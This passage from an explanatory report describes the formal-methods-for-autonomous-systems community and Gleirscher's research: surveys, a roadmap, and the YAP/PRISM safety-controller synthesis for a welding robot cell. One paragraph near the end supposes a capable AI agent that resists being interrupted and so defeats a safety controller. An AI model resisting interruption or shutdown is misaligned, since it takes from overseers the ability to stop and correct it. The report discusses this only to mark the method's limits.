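FMAS had one reviewer from a company, the automotive software firm ETAS, while SafeAI had 18. Most of the other FMAS reviewers were at universities, and a few were at public bodies such as NASA and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. By 2025 FMAS had three company reviewers out of 40, from Amazon, Bosch and Kernkonzept.

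This comparison covers reviewers in a single year, and other years could look different. Jérémie Guiochet of Toulouse, for example, reviewed for SafeAI in 2023 and was on the FMAS committee by 2024. Committee lists also leave out authors and audiences. The two programmes for 2023 had no authors in common, which is consistent with the comparison of reviewers, but people can attend a workshop or read its papers without appearing in its records.

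### What the community thinks it lacks

At the 2025 FMAS meeting in Paris, participants discussed how language models were affecting their research and scientific publishing, according to the workshop's *2025 Discussion*. They also named human-computer interaction, uncertainty and scalability as grand challenges. The published summary is brief and includes no conclusions.

Angelo Ferrando made a more definite proposal in a vision paper at the same meeting. He argued that language models could help engineers turn ordinary English into formal specifications, with runtime monitors to guard against the models' mistakes. The year before, he and two colleagues had presented a tool that monitors whether chatbots follow an agreed pattern of conversation. This is probably the closest FMAS has come to the systems that most concern the AI safety community. The 2026 call went a little further, inviting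 papers on combining neural networks with logic, including in large language models.

The fullest account of what is missing comes from a separate five-day meeting at the Lorentz Center in the Netherlands in June 2024. The meeting brought FMAS together with AREA, a workshop on agents and robots whose members come mostly from AI and robotics. Gleirscher and Paterson were among the 30 or so participants. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. It lists Gleirscher at ENSTA, an engineering school in the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, so he may have left Bremen.

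Their most direct criticism is that FMAS "often lacks" detailed, industry-scale cases, which are more common at AREA. AREA's members tend not to know what formal methods can now do. FMAS had few company reviewers and experience reports in 2023, which makes the first criticism plausible.

The 11 case studies from the meeting show how much work remains. One is a hospital triage assistant, designed with clinicians, that nobody has yet evaluated on real patients. Another is a fire-fighting drone that still works only in simplified settings. The report classifies machine learning as "not central" in eight of the 11, so having more case studies like these would still leave many questions about learned systems unanswered.

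Farrell and colleagues also want shared benchmarks, since without them it is hard to tell which method is better. They see no settled way to combine a proof, a simulation and a physical test into one convincing argument. Two methods may appear to support the same claim while checking slightly different properties.

Their roadmap puts benchmark cases and standard terminology within ten years, reusable patterns for assurance cases at 10 to 20 years, and broad acceptance by regulators beyond that. This is slow compared with the pace of AI development. Its two warnings about AI in general concern the energy use of large language models and the loss of jobs, not a capable system pursuing the wrong goal.

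Some of the work on specifications is already under way. In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) started from a hazard analysis of a robot that helps people get dressed. Over ten weeks, they used NASA's FRET tool to translate 146 safety requirements from English into 117 formal ones. The total fell because some hazards led to the same requirement, although other requirements had to be split.

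To translate the requirements, they had to decide what vague words meant. "Timely" became 30 seconds in one requirement and five time steps in another. They took "high accuracy" in detecting possible collisions to mean a probability of at least 0.9, based on a specialist's experience of dressing experiments in the laboratory. A robot could meet that requirement and still miss one possible collision in ten. Safety engineers would have to judge whether this is safe enough, and an explicit number makes that question much easier to ask.

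## What Gleirscher's research brings to these workshops

Much of Gleirscher's research is about how to get from a hazard analysis to a machine that can be shown to handle the hazards. He has built a tool for part of that process and has asked engineers what stops them from using formal methods.

### Why robots need several methods

A factory robot's arm moves according to differential equations, its software switches between discrete states, and its sensors fail with some probability. Most formal methods describe only one of these behaviours well. Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock (2018) argued in *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods* that engineers should therefore combine several methods and give them a shared mathematical meaning, so that a result from one still holds in another.

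Suppose one engineer proves that a robot's software sends a stop command in time, and another proves that the robot's arm halts soon after a stop command. If the first engineer models "stop" as cutting the power and the second models it as braking under power, the two proofs together don't establish that the robot is safe.

Gleirscher and colleagues wanted to use the combined results in assurance cases. Engineers often write these arguments in ordinary language, which makes them slow to produce, hard to keep up to date and prone to fallacies. If each claim were linked to a formal model, software could gather some of the evidence and flag problems when the case changes. They proposed that there is "no stable path to assured autonomy" without integrated methods.

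This is a bold hypothesis, given how much they conceded. They wrote that there is little strong evidence that formal methods are effective, and that much of the existing evidence is anecdotal or comes from research labs. The methods are hard to learn, there is no agreed way to combine them for robots, and too few researchers work with industry. They also accepted that engineers should not change their procedures without compelling evidence. One way to get such evidence would be to compare ten projects that use formal methods with ten similar projects that don't.

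The group had studied 377 incident reports and found that few explained software faults in enough detail to show which methods might have prevented them. They illustrate the difficulty with Toyota's "unintended acceleration" case. Investigators first blamed floor mats and sticky pedals. A second investigation, by NASA experts, was inconclusive, and a third found defects in the control software and safety architecture that were likely causes of the accident.

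Another objection was that there is too much to prove. Two software measurement researchers had estimated that Windows 7 contained about 32,000 algorithms that could be proved correct, and that proving them all would take one engineer 36 years at four proofs a day. Gleirscher and colleagues replied that the researchers had treated proof as largely manual work, when tools were already automating it. Automation has advanced much further since then.

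Robotics researchers have moved slightly towards combining formal methods. In *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 181 papers from 2007 to 2024 and found that 31 (17%) used several formal approaches. An earlier survey of papers up to 2018 put the share at 13%. Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues also found more work on generating controllers automatically and on checking probabilities, both central to Gleirscher's own method.

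### What engineers said about formal methods

In *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2018) reported a survey of people who work on critical software. They advertised it in LinkedIn groups, on mailing lists and elsewhere online between August 2017 and March 2019, and got 216 responses. About half of the respondents had used formal methods as engineers or consultants, and 72% had used them as researchers, lecturers or students. Two thirds had more than three years' experience with them.

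Respondents mostly wanted to use formal methods more, especially in industry. Thirty-six had never applied them in any field, but only 19 had no plans to do so. Private interest was the main motivation, and regulators had little influence. This fits Gleirscher and colleagues' finding that major safety standards "highly recommend" formal methods for the most critical systems but do not require them.

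Respondents rated scalability, meaning whether the methods still work on large and varied systems, as the toughest obstacle, followed by skills and education. People with more experience were more likely to call the obstacles tough, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole problem. But they were also more likely to want to use the methods again.

The survey's main weakness is its sample. Gleirscher and Marmsoler estimated that they had reached up to 20,000 people, which puts the response rate at 1% to 2%. They noted that their sample was larger than the 196 answers needed for a margin of error below 7%. But that calculation assumes a random sample, and the respondents were volunteers, many of them from groups where formal methods experts gather. Gleirscher and Marmsoler also didn't record where respondents lived, so the "Europe and North America" in the subtitle is based mostly on where they advertised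 the survey.

The survey is therefore decent evidence of what bothers people who already know formal methods, but it doesn't reliably show how many engineers want them. Its conclusions are more credible because a British survey from the early 1990s reached nearly the same ones, although that survey didn't report scalability as an obstacle.

### Should every student learn them?

If skills are an obstacle, one response is to teach formal methods to every computer scientist. Curriculum guidelines from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) did not assume that every computer science graduate would need them. In response, the teaching committee of Formal Methods Europe (FME), an association of researchers and practitioners, organised a special journal issue, according to FME's *Does every Computer Scientist need to know Formal Methods?* (2024).

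Gleirscher, Broy, Brucker and seven others wrote an article in that issue with the same title, *Does Every Computer Scientist Need to Know Formal Methods?* (December 2024). They answered yes. As with databases, they argued, not every graduate will work with formal methods, but every graduate should understand how they work. They added that developers unaware of the benefits of formal methods cannot be called computer scientists or software engineers.

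Their practical suggestions are milder. Lecturers could write programming assignments with precise specifications, so that students don't rush into solving the wrong problem. At Carnegie Mellon University, students first write robot controllers they believe are correct, then develop formally verified ones. The first controllers have bugs despite the students' best efforts.

Valmari and Halttunen, of the University of Jyväskylä in Finland, disagree about how widely useful the methods are. They acknowledge huge progress but think formal methods are still too expensive for anything except specialised use. The survey offers some support to both sides. More teaching would help with skills but would do little about scalability, which respondents rated as the harder problem.

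### From a list of hazards to a controller

Gleirscher's most concrete contribution is a method for designing safety controllers, the parts of machines that detect hazards during operation and act to prevent harm. He and Radu Calinescu applied it to a robot in *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (Gleirscher and Calinescu, 2020). His FMAS paper that year, *YAP* (Gleirscher, 2020), is a hands-on guide to the software, whose name stands for "YAP Against Perils".

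The robot works in a manufacturing cell at a British company, and the University of Sheffield has a replica. A worker puts a metal part on a workbench. The robot arm picks it up, carries it to a spot welder, helps to weld it and brings it back. The existing safety system triggers an emergency stop if a person approaches the welder or reaches into the workbench while the machines are active. This is safe but disruptive, and a controller with more options might keep the work going.

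An engineer first lists the hazards, such as the worker being close to the welding spot while the robot and welder are running. The engineer then lists possible responses, such as stopping the arm, slowing it down, limiting its force or telling the worker to leave, and says when normal work can resume. The engineer scores each response for how much it disrupts production and annoys the worker, and scores each change of operating mode for whether it makes the cell safer or riskier. YAP uses the mode scores to rule out any response that would switch to a riskier mode.

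YAP converts this list into part of a Markov decision process, a probabilistic model in which a system moves between states. Each state allows several actions, and each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities. In this case, the worker has a 10% chance of entering the cell despite knowing that the machines are active. The range finder has a 5% chance of missing the worker. If the controller does not detect the hazard or react in time, there is a 20% chance of an accident.

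**Search for a policy.** A program called PRISM searches for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that does best on whatever the engineer cares about, within any limits. For example, it can look for the policy that will:

maximise E[productivity], subject to E[risk] ≤ r and E[severity] ≤ s

E is again an average, risk and severity are totals of the engineer's scores, and r and s are the limits.

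A small invented example shows how a limit changes the answer. When a worker approaches, stopping the robot carries a 0.1% chance of harm and costs 60 seconds. Slowing it carries a 0.4% chance and costs 10 seconds. If the limit is 0.5%, both responses are allowed and the search picks slowing because it is quicker. If the limit is 0.2%, the robot has to stop. With 20 approaches in a shift, the stricter limit costs 20 minutes instead of just over three. (A real factory would want much lower risks than these.)

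Once the policy is fixed, the model's behaviour depends only on chance, so PRISM can calculate how likely various outcomes are. It can check, for instance, whether the controller always responds to a detected hazard and whether the cell can finish its work afterwards. Checking is a separate step because PRISM can't combine all of these checks with the search for a policy.

### How well it worked

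Gleirscher and Calinescu built seven versions of the model, adding one hazard or accident each time. The first had 322 states and the last had 21,670. For the last version, YAP took 0.16 seconds to generate its part of the model, and PRISM took less than a minute for each search. These times are encouraging, but the cell has one robot, one welder and one worker, and the number of states still grew almost seventyfold.

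They then measured how often the cell got from a hazardous state back to a safe one without an accident. They ran three searches with different goals, and the results for the last version, with every hazard and accident included, were:

| What the search favoured | Worst starting state | Average | Best starting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing risk and finishing the tasks | 0% | 94% | 100% |
| Productivity and finishing the tasks | 0% | 72% | 100% |
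| Controller responses with the best effort and nuisance scores | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The third search scored 100% throughout in six of the seven versions, and at least 95% in the other. The productivity search did much worse because it had no limit on risk, so it could choose a path that led to an accident.

The 100% applies only to states in which the sensors have already detected the hazard, so it leaves out the times when the range finder misses the worker. In the simplest case, the chance that the worker enters, the range finder misses them and an accident follows is 10% × 5% × 20%, or 0.1%. A better choice of response can't reduce this, because the controller has no detected hazard to respond to. Only a better sensor, or a second one, would help.

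The search chose actions for the worker and the robot as well as for the controller. A policy can therefore look safe partly because the search chose helpful actions for the worker. Gleirscher and Calinescu acknowledged this and planned to use game theory to separate the controller's contribution from those of the worker and the robot.

### When the model is wrong

The main objection to this approach is that its guarantee, like any proof, covers only the model, and only the hazards that somebody listed. The model of the cell includes four possible locations for the worker, but not the exact distance between a hand and the arm. It includes only one worker, so it doesn't cover what happens if a colleague walks in to help.

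The probabilities are uncertain too. Gleirscher and Calinescu could not collect data from the factory and called their numbers "best guesses". In the YAP paper, Gleirscher used a 5% chance of an accident for the same hazard at the welder instead of 20%. Such guesses are fine for demonstrating a tool, but the results can't be taken as the accident rate of a real factory.

Gleirscher and colleagues had already replied to this objection in general terms. They argued that no model can match a physical system exactly, and that a model that came close would be as hard to understand as the system itself. They thought engineers should judge a model by how informative it is and choose one detailed enough for the problem. For the robot, Gleirscher and Calinescu added that workplace safety rules already assume trained workers who make mistakes but aren't malicious. They planned to test the controller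 in a simulator and in the Sheffield replica, and offered their results as one piece of evidence for an assurance case.

This is a reasonable defence of using models, and writing the assumptions down at least lets other people challenge them. But the guarantee is only as good as the hazard analysis, which people still do. If nobody thought of the second worker, PRISM will not find the omission, however thoroughly it checks everything else.

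### What it offers for learned systems

The method could be useful for a machine with a learned component if the safety controller stays outside that component, like the separate safety system on the nuclear inspection robot. If a neural network planned the arm's movements, the engineer would have to treat the network as unpredictable and show that the controller can handle the worst movements it might plan. That is harder than the task in the 2020 experiments.

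The method offers much less for systems with open-ended behaviour, such as an AI agent that writes code, sends messages and uses other software. Nobody can list all its possible actions or the ways they could cause harm. There may be no sensor for the hazard, and stopping the agent doesn't undo the messages it has already sent. The method also assumes that nothing in the model is trying to defeat the controller. Gleirscher and Calinescu left malicious operators to future work, and a capable AI system that resisted being interrupted would pose a similar problem.

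Formal methods researchers know that their field has a gap in learned systems. Gleirscher and colleagues listed the assurance of systems that use machine learning as an open question. Of the 181 robotics papers that Azaiez and colleagues reviewed, 31 applied formal methods to a learned component. The yearly number was rising but was still no more than six in 2024.

No statement by Gleirscher himself on AI alignment or advanced AI was found. The closest is a short section on AI in the article by Broy and colleagues, which gives three reasons why learned systems are hard to verify. Their behaviour depends on training data, they contain no human-written algorithm to analyse, and their requirements are often just error rates. If 10,000 cars each pass ten stop signs a day, a system that recognises 99.99% of stop signs will still miss ten a day in total.

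Broy and colleagues also expected AI tools that write software to make precise specifications more important, since code can't be checked until someone has said what it should do. They focused on whether AI systems and their code meet a specification, and did not discuss systems that pursue their own goals. They thought progress would need people trained in both formal methods and AI.
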